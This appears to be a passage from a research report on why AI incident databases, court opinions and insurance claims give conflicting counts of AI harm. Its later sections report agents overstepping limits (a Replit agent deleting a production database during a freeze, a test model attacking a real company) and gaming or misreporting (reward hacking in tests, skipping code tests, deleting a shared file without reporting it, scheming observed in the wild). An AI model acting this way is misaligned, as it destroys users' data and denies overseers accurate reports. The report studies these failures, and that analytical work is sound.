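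Repetition and composite stories therefore more than explain the gap for this question. The result may not hold for other subjects, because chatbots and suicide attract unusually heavy coverage, with new articles at every stage of a lawsuit, and because the researchers could search only a filtered part of the OECD's data. The OECD might well hold real events that the AIID lacks, such as a local welfare system's errors that only Portuguese newspapers reported.

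Nobody has published an estimate of how many records the OECD's monitor holds for the average event. If the average were two, the gap between the databases would shrink from eleven times to about five and a half. The monitor's recent entries show that it still splits single events into several records. Two hazards dated 12 September 2026 both describe calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Another entry, dated 2 December, lists Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books as a new incident, although Anthropic had used the books years earlier.

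### Four chances multiplied together

A simple model extends the filters described earlier from databases to courts and insurers, and helps to separate changes in harm from changes in record-keeping:

recorded count = true events × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported × chance of being admitted × chance of being kept

Each chance applies only to events that passed the previous step. An event is "noticed" when somebody recognises the harm and connects it with AI, "reported" when the information reaches the database, court or insurer, "admitted" when the event passes the scheme's test, and "kept" when it remains a separate record. In the OECD's case, one event can produce several records, so the last factor can exceed 1 and is better read as the average number of records per event.

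Because the four chances multiply, a 20 per cent rise in each would double the count without any extra harm. A rise of about 12 per cent in each would produce the AIID's 55 per cent increase between 2024 and 2025. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that AI incidents in the same database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, which would require slightly smaller rises each year. Rises of that size are plausible because journalists and the public were learning to recognise AI failures in the years after ChatGPT's release. Harm may also have increased, but the count alone doesn't show that it did.

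The table shows an invented case in which AI systems cause 10,000 harmful events in each of two years. In the second year, people get better at spotting AI failures, contributors send more of them to the database, and insurers introduce exclusions.

| Record | Year | Noticed | Reported | Admitted | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | 1 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 80 |
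| Incident database | 2 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 80% | 180 |
| Court opinions | 1 | 20% | 2% | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| Court opinions | 2 | 30% | 2% | 50% | 50% | 15 |
| Insurance payments | 1 | 20% | 5% | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| Insurance payments | 2 | 30% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 15 |

In the courts, a harm is "reported" when a victim sues, "admitted" when the claim gets past early obstacles such as standing, and "kept" when the case ends in a written opinion rather than a settlement. In insurance, a harm is "admitted" when the policy covers the loss and "kept" when the loss exceeds the deductible.

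The database grows by 125 per cent, court opinions grow by 50 per cent and insurance payments fall by half. Someone who followed only one of these records could reasonably conclude that AI harm was rising sharply, rising steadily or falling, depending on the record. Even if the true number of events had halved to 5,000 in the second year, the database would still have grown from 80 records to 90.

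The model also shows why a single correction factor can't correct a count. A multiplier that turned 80 records into 10,000 events in the first year would turn 180 records into 22,500 in the second. The chance of being recorded also differs between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. It could affect far more people than a fatal car crash and leave no record.

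### One faulty version and 3,000 damaged homes

Suppose a company sells heating controllers that run on an AI model. In a cold week, a faulty version of the model turns off the heating in 3,000 homes, and their pipes burst. Everybody agrees on these facts, but their incident counts still range from 1 to 3,000.

| What someone counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Damaged homes | 3,000 |
| Faulty versions of the model | 1 |
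| AIID records | Probably 1, covering all the homes |
| OECD records | 1, or several if coverage of the recall and the lawsuits forms new clusters |
| Lawsuits against the company | 1 if the owners join a class action, up to 3,000 if they sue separately |
| Occurrences under the company's liability policy, cause test | Probably 1 |
| Occurrences under the same policy, effect test | 3,000 |
| Claims on the owners' home insurance | Up to 3,000, probably filed as burst pipes |

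The home insurers would have the most complete list of victims, but nobody searching their files for AI losses would find it. The manufacturer's liability insurer would know that AI was involved but might record all the claims as a single loss.

All of these totals are correct, but each needs a different denominator. If the company has 600,000 controllers in use, the fault damaged 0.5 per cent of its customers' homes, which is the figure a buyer would want. If the company released 12 versions of the model that year, about 8 per cent of them were faulty, which is more useful to its engineers. Dividing one faulty version by 600,000 homes would give a reassuringly small number that measures neither the share of homes damaged nor the share of versions that were faulty.

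The choice also affects trends. If three minor faults damaged ten homes each the following year, the number of AIID records would rise from one to three, while the number of damaged homes would fall by 99 per cent.

In the real database, incidents of very different sizes each add one to the annual count. Incident 1256 covers deepfake investment advertisements that reportedly defrauded 5,000 Swedes of 500 million kronor, and Incident 1306 covers a Florida couple who reportedly lost $45,000 to a fake Elon Musk. A third incident covers at least 19 reported cases of Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped school buses, and a fourth covers a Waymo car that reportedly killed a cat in San Francisco.

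### Label errors in rare categories

Researchers often want to know what proportion of incidents fall into a rare category. A labelling tool that is right most of the time can still get that proportion badly wrong.

Two figures describe the tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the proportion of true cases that it labels correctly. Specificity is the proportion of other records that it correctly leaves out. If *p* is the true proportion of cases, the tool will report:

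apparent rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Suppose wrongful arrests make up 2 per cent of a database of 1,000 records, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent. It finds 16 of the 20 true cases. It also wrongly labels 3 per cent of the other 980 records, or about 29. In total it labels about 45 records as wrongful arrests, so the apparent rate is 4.5 per cent, more than twice the true rate. Only about a third of the labelled records are wrongful arrests.

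The false labels come from the large group of ordinary records, so their number barely changes when the number of real cases does. If wrongful arrests doubled from 2 to 4 per cent of the database, the apparent rate would rise only from 4.5 to 6.1 per cent, an increase of about a third. If there were none, the tool would still label 3 per cent of records as wrongful arrests. The tool underestimates common categories. A category that made up half the database would appear to be 41.5 per cent of it.

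Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the unrounded apparent rate of 4.54 per cent, the formula gives 0.0154 ÷ 0.77, which is the true rate of 2 per cent. To use it, a researcher needs both accuracy figures, measured on records like those in the database. Somebody therefore has to label a random sample carefully, including many records that the tool did not label positive, because checking only the positive labels can't reveal the missed cases.

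The correction is also very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the researcher assumed a specificity of 96 per cent instead of 97, the corrected rate would be 0.7 per cent, and at 98 per cent it would be 3.3 per cent. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, would take about 1,100 records that are not in the category. The two human checks of labels discussed earlier used 150 incidents and 50 court opinions. Samples of that size can show whether a scheme works reasonably well for common categories, but they can't support a corrected rate for a category that makes up 2 per cent of the data.

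### Duplicates in pooled data

Researchers sometimes combine databases to get a larger sample. In a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, Popchanovska and colleagues used 9,705 entries: 1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. They acknowledge that they did not remove events that appear in more than one repository. Their data therefore contain fewer than 9,705 distinct events, but nobody knows how many fewer.

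They represented each entry by a single news article so that heavily reported incidents wouldn't count more than others within a repository. This works for the AIID, which normally groups the articles about an event under one entry, but less well for the OECD's monitor, where a famous event can have four entries and so contribute four articles.

Duplicates distort totals the most. They affect percentages only if the duplicated events differ from the rest, as famous events usually do, since they are more likely to lead to lawsuits and public apologies. Pooling also gives the largest source the most weight. The response types that Popchanovska and colleagues added to an existing list made up 36.9 per cent of labels in the AIID, 37.1 per cent in AIAAIC and 41.9 per cent in the OECD's data. The pooled figure would be 40.1 per cent, which mostly reflects the OECD's data. The researchers reported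 the three figures separately, so readers can see that the finding doesn't depend on one database.

Duplicates are easier to spot among court cases than among news events, because each case has named parties, while two headlines about one event may not share a single name. Trout and colleagues checked 415 entries in George Washington University's database of AI litigation and found only four pairs that described the same dispute. One was a defamation claim against OpenAI that was listed under both a state and a federal court.

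### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

Overlap between databases is a nuisance for anyone adding them up, but it can in principle reveal how many events both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. Epidemiologists apply it to overlapping lists of patients. The basic formula is:

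*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose one database lists 400 events (*n*₁), another lists 300 (*n*₂), and 60 appear on both lists (*m*). The second database includes 60 of the first one's 400 events, or 15 per cent. If it also includes 15 per cent of all events, the estimated total (*N*) is 2,000. The two lists together contain 640 different events, so 1,360 would be missing from both.

This method works only if being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases are far from meeting this condition. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, and a dramatic story in a large newspaper is likely to reach both. If this raises the overlap from 60 events to 150, the estimate drops from 2,000 to 800, even though the true number hasn't changed. At worst, the method estimates the number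 of newsworthy AI failures and leaves out every harm that journalists would never cover.

Differences in definition push the estimate in the opposite direction, making it too high. If 100 of the second database's 300 events were copyright disputes that the first database's rules excluded, they could not appear on both lists. Removing them lowers the estimate from 2,000 to 400 × 200 ÷ 60, or about 1,330. Duplicates also inflate the estimate. If the 300 records described only 150 events, counting each event once would give 1,000. Failed matches inflate it too. A researcher who recognised only 40 of the 60 shared events would get 3,000.

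These errors can partly cancel out, which makes the method more dangerous because it can give a plausible estimate even when its assumptions fail. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still can't estimate how many events had no chance of appearing on any list.

A second list would need to come from somewhere other than the news, such as hospital records or insurers' claim files. The chart in *Growing number of AI incidents*, from the research institute of the large reinsurer Swiss Re, does not qualify because it draws on the AIID as well as a litigation database. If it rises together with the AIID, that does not independently confirm the increase. HAI observes that the AIID and the OECD's monitor both show a sharp increase, but this is also weak evidence because more AI news would raise both.

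### The missing denominator

Even a complete count of harmful events would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because their use has grown so quickly. Calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, patients treated or conversations held. For most AI systems, the operating company doesn't publish one.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to calculate a rate for US conversations about suicide or self-harm. They started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage to the estimated number of US chatbot users, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's own tests to estimate that chatbots responded badly about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August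 and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses per 100 relevant conversations | 60 | 33 |

On these figures, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. Both matter, because a public health service has to deal with the number and a developer can influence the rate. The incident records alone would have suggested only that the problem was getting worse.

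The estimate is much less certain than the table suggests. It assumes that people use all chatbots as they use ChatGPT and that all chatbots respond as OpenAI's models do, although OpenAI's share of users was falling. The tests used especially difficult conversations, so 60 per cent may be too high for ordinary ones. A bad response also does not necessarily lead to an injury. When the researchers allowed for rough margins of error, their model gave a 59 per cent probability that exposure was rising while the rate fell, a 10 per cent probability that both were rising, and a 32 per cent probability that the data were inconclusive.

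Trout and colleagues attempted a broader measure, an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. They combined AIID incidents, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into an incident index, and user numbers, computing volume and business spending into a usage index. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80 per cent. They treat this as evidence, but not proof, that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

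That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the ratio could fall even if the systems were no safer. If the AIID's editors can add only so many records a month, it will fall whenever use grows faster than their capacity. Trout and colleagues accept that under-reporting has probably grown. They also recalculated the ratio with one or two data sources removed, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. This rules out a single odd source as the cause, but it can't detect a bias that most of the sources share.

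Their only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and related reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the first to the second fell by about 12 per cent. This comparison covers only one year, and moderation figures rise when a company looks harder for violations. Still, the gap between this and the 80 per cent fall suggests that much of the larger fall comes from a mismatch between what the numerator and denominator measure.

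The frequency of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because fraudsters don't report how many people they failed to fool. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, and they could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by using a weak substitute for the number of people targeted.

### Losses that leave the insurers' data

Insurers could supply two figures that the public databases lack, the number of customers they cover and the cost of each loss. But their records include only losses that somebody claims for. As AI exclusions spread, many losses will drop out of these records even though they still happen.

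Recorded AI claims could rise even as insurance covers fewer AI-related losses. Suppose a group of insurers' customers have 200 such losses a year. At first, ordinary policies cover all of them without mentioning AI, and claims staff mark only ten as involving AI because they have no reason to ask. The insurers then exclude AI from ordinary policies and sell separate AI policies, which cover 60 of the 200 losses. Staff mark all 60 as AI claims because these policies cover nothing else.

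The customers have the same 200 losses as before, but the insurers pay for 70 per cent fewer of them and record six times as many AI claims. Executives might conclude from the drop in payments that AI had become safer, or raise prices because recorded AI claims had risen.

The 140 missing losses would also be hard to recover later. A company that knows its policy excludes AI has little reason to tell the insurer about a failure, and Trout and colleagues note that businesses avoid disclosing AI failures to protect their reputations. The remaining data would be biased too. If insurers exclude the customers who rely most heavily on AI, the remaining claims will come from cautious users, and premiums based on them will be too low for everyone else.

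Deductibles have a similar effect on small losses, and a change in deductibles can look like a change in risk. If an insurer raised its deductible from $5,000 to $10,000, losses of $8,000 would no longer appear among its payments. Insurers can correct for this only if customers still report small losses.

### Comparisons that hold up

A comparison over time is most reliable when it uses one database, one counting unit and one set of rules. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias cancels out of a trend. If a monitor finds 5 per cent of events in both years, its count will grow at the true rate. Stability is a demanding condition, and the OECD's change of method in November 2024 breaks it for any records not yet relabelled. A comparison of two later years is more reliable, provided that the language models and the amount of AI news haven't changed much.

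Comparing categories within one database avoids differences between schemes' definitions, but the results still depend on where the editors look. In the three months to April 2026, scams and consumer fraud that used synthetic media were the largest group of new AIID records, with 22 of 109. In the same months, Atherton was searching news sources and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe, where many of the scams came from. The count shows that such scams are common in the places searched, but it would be risky to conclude that they had become a larger share of AI harm worldwide.

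Counts are also good evidence for minimums. If a database holds 50 well-documented wrongful arrests, not counting duplicates and unproven allegations, at least 50 have happened. Mengesha and colleagues regard even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That is probably true of the total, but it relies on a judgement about under-reporting that doesn't follow from the records. For a narrow category with heavy press coverage, the count can exceed the true number, as the reduction from 77 records to three cases shows.

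Rates are trustworthy when the harm and the exposure are measured in the same population. Crashes per mile for one company's driverless cars meet this standard if the company has to report every crash. Mengesha and colleagues list vehicle crash filings among the few sources that allow direct measurement. Less press coverage can't lower that rate, but a move to easier roads could, so comparing rates also requires similar driving conditions.

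Very large differences in incident counts can be informative even when the counts contain a lot of error. Before treating a rise as real, a researcher can work out how much the chances of an incident being noticed, reported, admitted to the database and kept there would have to change to produce it. A 55 per cent rise needs only small changes. For a hundredfold rise within one year, in a database with the same editors and rules, each of the four chances would have to more than triple if they all rose by the same factor, which is impossible for any chance that already exceeds one in three.

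## How the mismatch affects which alignment failures get attention

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an event that caused real data loss. It was probably an alignment failure too, since the agent did what its user had forbidden. But someone searching an incident database, court opinions or an insurer's files for alignment failures could easily miss it. That matters if people use those records to decide which AI problems to work on.

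### Where alignment failures end up

In the AI Incident Database (AIID), 261 of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, or 26.42 per cent, come under the heading "AI system safety, failures and limitations" in MIT's domain taxonomy. That share overstates how many involve the problems that alignment researchers study, because 253 of the 261 are in "lack of capability or robustness", the subdomain for systems that perform unreliably. The other eight incidents are spread across four subdomains, which include "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The database's summary gives no separate figure for that subdomain, but it can't contain more than eight incidents, or 0.8 per cent of those labelled.

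Even that ceiling depends on labels that change. An older version of the AI Incident Database summary had 270 incidents in the domain, nine more than the later version, although the database had grown since. Editors or the classifier must have moved or removed at least nine incidents, more than the domain now has outside the unreliability subdomain.

To tell an unintended aim from unreliability, a labeller has to know why the system acted as it did. The Replit agent lacked capability if it misread its instructions or lost track of them, but it had an aim that its user didn't share if it understood them and deleted the database anyway because that was the quickest way to finish. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident databases usually lack the evidence needed to decide, such as the agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning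 that a model writes out as it works. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. A journalist would normally see only the result, so a labeller who relies on press reports has good reason to choose "lack of capability", which assumes less. The low count therefore doesn't show whether alignment failures are rare or common.

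Users who report AI harms don't usually guess at the cause. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which derives a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit posts, has no exact counterpart to the MIT subdomain. Its nearest labels are failures to follow instructions and "runaway" agent actions, and both could cover a confused agent as well as a misaligned one.

A court would treat the Replit deletion as negligence or breach of contract, whatever the agent's goal was. Yu and Hutson note that risk alone is not enough for a legal claim, so there would be no case if a safeguard had blocked the deletion.

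Insurers would also sort the loss by its consequences. An analyst searching their claims for alignment failures would find the failures filed as faulty services, break-ins or losses that an AI exclusion left uncovered.

### Three rankings of the same harms

Discrimination, privacy and intellectual property are the only types of harm that match even roughly between the AIID's incidents and Yu and Hutson's court opinions. Of the three, discrimination has the most incidents, followed by privacy and then intellectual property, while the order is reversed for court opinions.

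Ranking harms by money gives a third order, in which copyright stands out because of one case. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) dates the final approval to July 2026. The settled claims concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books and did not depend on what its models later wrote. The settlement was so big in large part because US copyright law allows courts to award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully copies, without proof of financial loss, whereas no statute sets a sum for each time an AI agent disobeys its user.

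A ranking by money could easily change because it depends on so few cases. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its collection of facial recognition data, slightly less than Anthropic's settlement. Adding the $650 million that Facebook earlier agreed to pay users in Illinois would put privacy ahead of copyright. Known payments for discrimination are far smaller. The tutoring company iTutorGroup, for example, agreed to pay $365,000 over software that allegedly rejected older job applicants.

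| Type of harm | AIID incidents (of 988) | Federal court opinions (of 342) | Example of a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 147 (14.9%) | 22 (6.4%) | $365,000 (iTutorGroup) |
| Privacy | 76 (7.7%) | 43 (12.6%) | $1.4 billion (Meta, to Texas) |
| Intellectual property | 2 (0.2%) | 135 (39.5%) | $1.5 billion (Anthropic) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 8 at most (0.8%) | No matching topic | None known |

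A funder who set priorities by recorded incidents, court opinions or payouts would have little reason to spend anything on alignment. They would rank discrimination well above copyright if they went by incidents, and well below it if they went by court opinions or payouts.

Using a different collection of news reports could also change the order. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of AI incidents from the news, uses the same MIT subdomains and puts 18.16 per cent of its incidents under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. At most six of the AIID's 988 incidents can belong there. Unreliability is the largest subdomain in both collections, but cyberattacks would look like a leading problem only to a reader of RiskNet. AI pursuing its own goals is not among RiskNet's six most frequent subdomains, so its share there is below 6 per cent.

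Experts who judge severity rank the harms differently again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts estimated the chance that each of the 24 MIT subdomains would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For AI misalignment, the average was about 17 per cent if organisations and governments took no extra precautions, and 9 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective ones. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent without extra precautions. The AIID has at most eight incidents in these two subdomains combined.

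These percentages are averages of opinion and may be too high. The experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, and people who choose to study a danger may well think it more serious than others do. But a low incident count can't refute the percentages, because the AIID would have few or no records of a catastrophe that hadn't happened yet.

### Developers, researchers and incident records

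*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares risks named by developers, risks named by researchers and harms in incident records. The developers' risks came from model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, which contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The researchers' risks were 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the harms came from the 869 incidents that the AIID held in January 2025. GPT-4o labelled the model cards and the incidents with the MIT domains.

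| MIT domain | Developers | Researchers | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% with the domain below | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
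| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The 40 per cent figure for researchers is the remainder after subtracting the shares of the other five domains. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook fraud and misinformation. Fraud, scams and manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of recorded harms.

AI pursuing its own goals made up less than 1 per cent of both the risks developers described and the recorded harms. The model cards date from July 2024, when developers were usually describing models that produced text or images and had little opportunity to act on their own. The incidents date from January 2025 or earlier, when journalists had few autonomous agents to write about. Because both figures share this limitation, they do not independently confirm that the problem is small, and they are of little use for judging the agents of 2026.

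The developers' figures include duplicates, and about 96 per cent of the risk sections in the model cards were exact copies of others. Copying doesn't seem to explain the main result, because Rao and colleagues report the same 44 and 37 per cent for their catalogue of 2,863 unique risks.

A more serious problem is that the shares don't measure how concerned people are. A researcher who lists risks normally names fraud once, however common it is, while an incident database adds a record for each scam its editors accept. Fraud's share of the researchers' risks would therefore stay low even if they all thought it the most urgent problem. Rao and colleagues' data can show which risks people forget to mention, but they are weak evidence of where people put their effort.

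### Failures that show up in tests

Tests can reveal alignment failures that never reach a newspaper, a court or an insurer. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own tests. One test covers reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing what the user wanted. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

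OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Incident records could not have shown these differences, because nobody knows how many tasks each model attempted in ordinary use. If the deletion had happened in a real company, the company might have restored the file in an afternoon, and the incident would probably have left no public record unless someone documented a serious consequence.

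It is harder to establish whether cheating on small tasks predicts anything worse. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes the view in its title, which extends the concern to "settings where the stakes are higher". InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August finding by Anthropic researchers that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. That makes the link plausible, but it doesn't show that a model with twice the cheating rate is twice as dangerous.

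The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the same behaviour in cybersecurity tasks. It counts an action as cheating if it goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of 475 runs, GPT-5.4 in 14.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent. Differences this small could easily be chance, so Sol did not stand out from OpenAI's other models, although Sol's agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. One event is not enough to judge the test by, and the other models may never have had the same opportunity. AISI also treats its rates as minimums, because its automated monitor can miss some cheating.

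Cheating rates in tests also depend on the denominator and the prompt. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. Earlier audits of a similar benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs and 3.4 per cent of successful attempts. Kouremetis's models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so passes by cheating were about 15 per cent of all attempts. A headline could correctly use either 37 or 15 per cent. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent when the prompt forbade specific behaviour and threatened automatic failure, so two laboratories using different prompts could report very different rates for the same model.

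Tests also can't show what happens in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched more than 183,000 conversations and command-line sessions that people had posted on X for evidence of scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned goals. It found 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The paper argues that databases built on news are unlikely to capture such cases because journalists prefer emotive stories with measurable harm, such as a death.

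The counts of 698 and at most eight use different thresholds. The 698 include behaviour that was misaligned but not secret, sometimes in a single action, and the AIID would reject many such cases because nobody was harmed. Screenshots can also be faked. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone doesn't explain the increase, though more use of agents might.

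AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds* reports that an observatory that also monitors X recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. News of the Hugging Face intrusion broke in July and may have prompted more people to post their own examples.

Disclosure can make careful companies look worse. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluation group's catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A ranking of developers by number of cases would make Anthropic look far worse than companies that had published nothing. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the seven best places in Gray Swan's cheating test.

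### Whether the counts misdirect effort

The best argument that the mismatch misdirects effort is that near misses don't appear in legal or loss records, and rarely appear in public ones. Kumar and colleagues' registry of 487 agent-related events includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. It also includes 285 research demonstrations and responsible disclosures, mostly about attacks, of which only five involved real harm. Security researchers evidently publish weaknesses before anyone is hurt, but failures without an attacker mostly become public after the harm has happened.

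This gap can carry over into evaluations. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a security test for AI agents, and found that all 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker. An agent that deletes files when no one is attacking it could pass every one. The researchers warn against using their counts to set testing priorities or estimate failure rates. Their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see these risks.

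Whether a failure becomes public can depend on luck. The AI Incident Database has a July 2026 record of an Anthropic cybersecurity test in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly attacked a real company whose web address matched a fictional target's. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data, and across four runs it continued after recognising that the target was probably real. If nobody had owned the address, the test would have had no victim and probably would not have been recorded.

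These gaps in the records are well documented, but the claim that they misdirect effort is an inference. It assumes that people with money or authority follow the counts in these records and would choose better without them.

There is some evidence that people want to set priorities by incident counts. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* presents its tracker, which now classifies 1,600 incidents, as a way to make the records more useful for policymaking. Rao and colleagues go further and advise researchers to focus more on malicious use, misinformation and discrimination, partly because incident data show how common they are. But they don't apply that reasoning consistently. When researchers give socioeconomic harms more space than the incidents would justify, Rao and colleagues call it forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear in the news. The same argument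 would justify giving alignment failures more space than their incident counts suggest.

But some important decisions clearly have not depended on the number of recorded incidents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a single internal event, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably be one record in the AIID, yet it led to a state lawsuit and contributed to proposals for a stronger law. Hundreds of recorded scams have not had an obviously greater effect on how laboratories train their models.

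Experts don't simply follow incident counts either. Saeri and colleagues' panel put power centralisation among the five most severe risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository places it under socioeconomic and environmental harms, a domain for which its *AI Incident Tracker* lists no more than three incidents in any year. If the experts had ranked risks by incident count, they would have put fraud far higher and power centralisation near the bottom.

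People who do set priorities by incident counts may be right to do so. The MIT AI Risk Repository attributes 57 per cent of the incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors, and across all years most such incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The victims of these frauds have already lost money, whereas the victims of a future loss of control are hypothetical. A bank or police force, which would know little about how to make a model obey instructions, would be using incident records sensibly if it put most of its AI budget into fighting deepfake scams.

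Misdirected effort is more likely among people who can see only the incident counts. OpenAI could respond to its research model because its own staff had the evidence. An insurer that prices cover from past claims, or a legislator who asks for the most common AI harms, lacks such evidence unless a developer discloses it. Nobody appears to have traced an actual budget or premium to an incident count, so the amount of misdirected effort is unknown. The most likely effect on alignment failures is delay, with insurers and legislators giving them attention only after agents have done expensive damage to somebody outside the laboratory.

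## Proposals for making the records comparable

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC repository describe similar events in very different forms. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) listed 26 fields that an incident record should contain and found only five of them in both databases: an identifier, a title, a date, the deployer and the developer. Neither database had a core field for severity or cause, although outside groups add some of this information to the AIID as optional labels.

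Agarwal and Nene want every database to adopt the same schema. That would make records easier to combine, but people could still disagree about what belongs in them. Agarwal and Nene judge incidents by the OECD's definition, but they doubt that it covers a lawsuit over copyright in training data. The OECD does count such infringement as harm.

### The OECD's common form

Perset and colleagues built their common reporting framework from 88 candidate fields, drawn from the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AI system classification scheme and product recall portal. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 that they considered essential, for a total of 29.

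The framework mainly standardises categories and severity. A reporter chooses from seven types of harm, or "other", and from five levels of severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The severity scale combines whether harm has happened with how bad it is or could be, so it is unclear whether a serious hazard at a chemical plant should rank above or below an ordinary incident such as an unfair account suspension.

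Another field records how the AI system was related to the event. One of its options is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which would put a teenager who trusted a chatbot too much in the same category as the criminals who defrauded Arup. Reporters can explain the difference in a text box, but it would not show in a count of how often each option was ticked.

Only seven of the framework's fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the event, the reporter's details, supporting material, severity and harm type. The date, the country, the system's name and its developer are optional, although they are needed to find duplicates. There is also no field for an incident number to link reports of the same event, so the framework does little to settle the counting unit. National authorities can make more fields mandatory, but if one country required the date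 and another the system's name, their records would still be hard to match even though both followed the framework.

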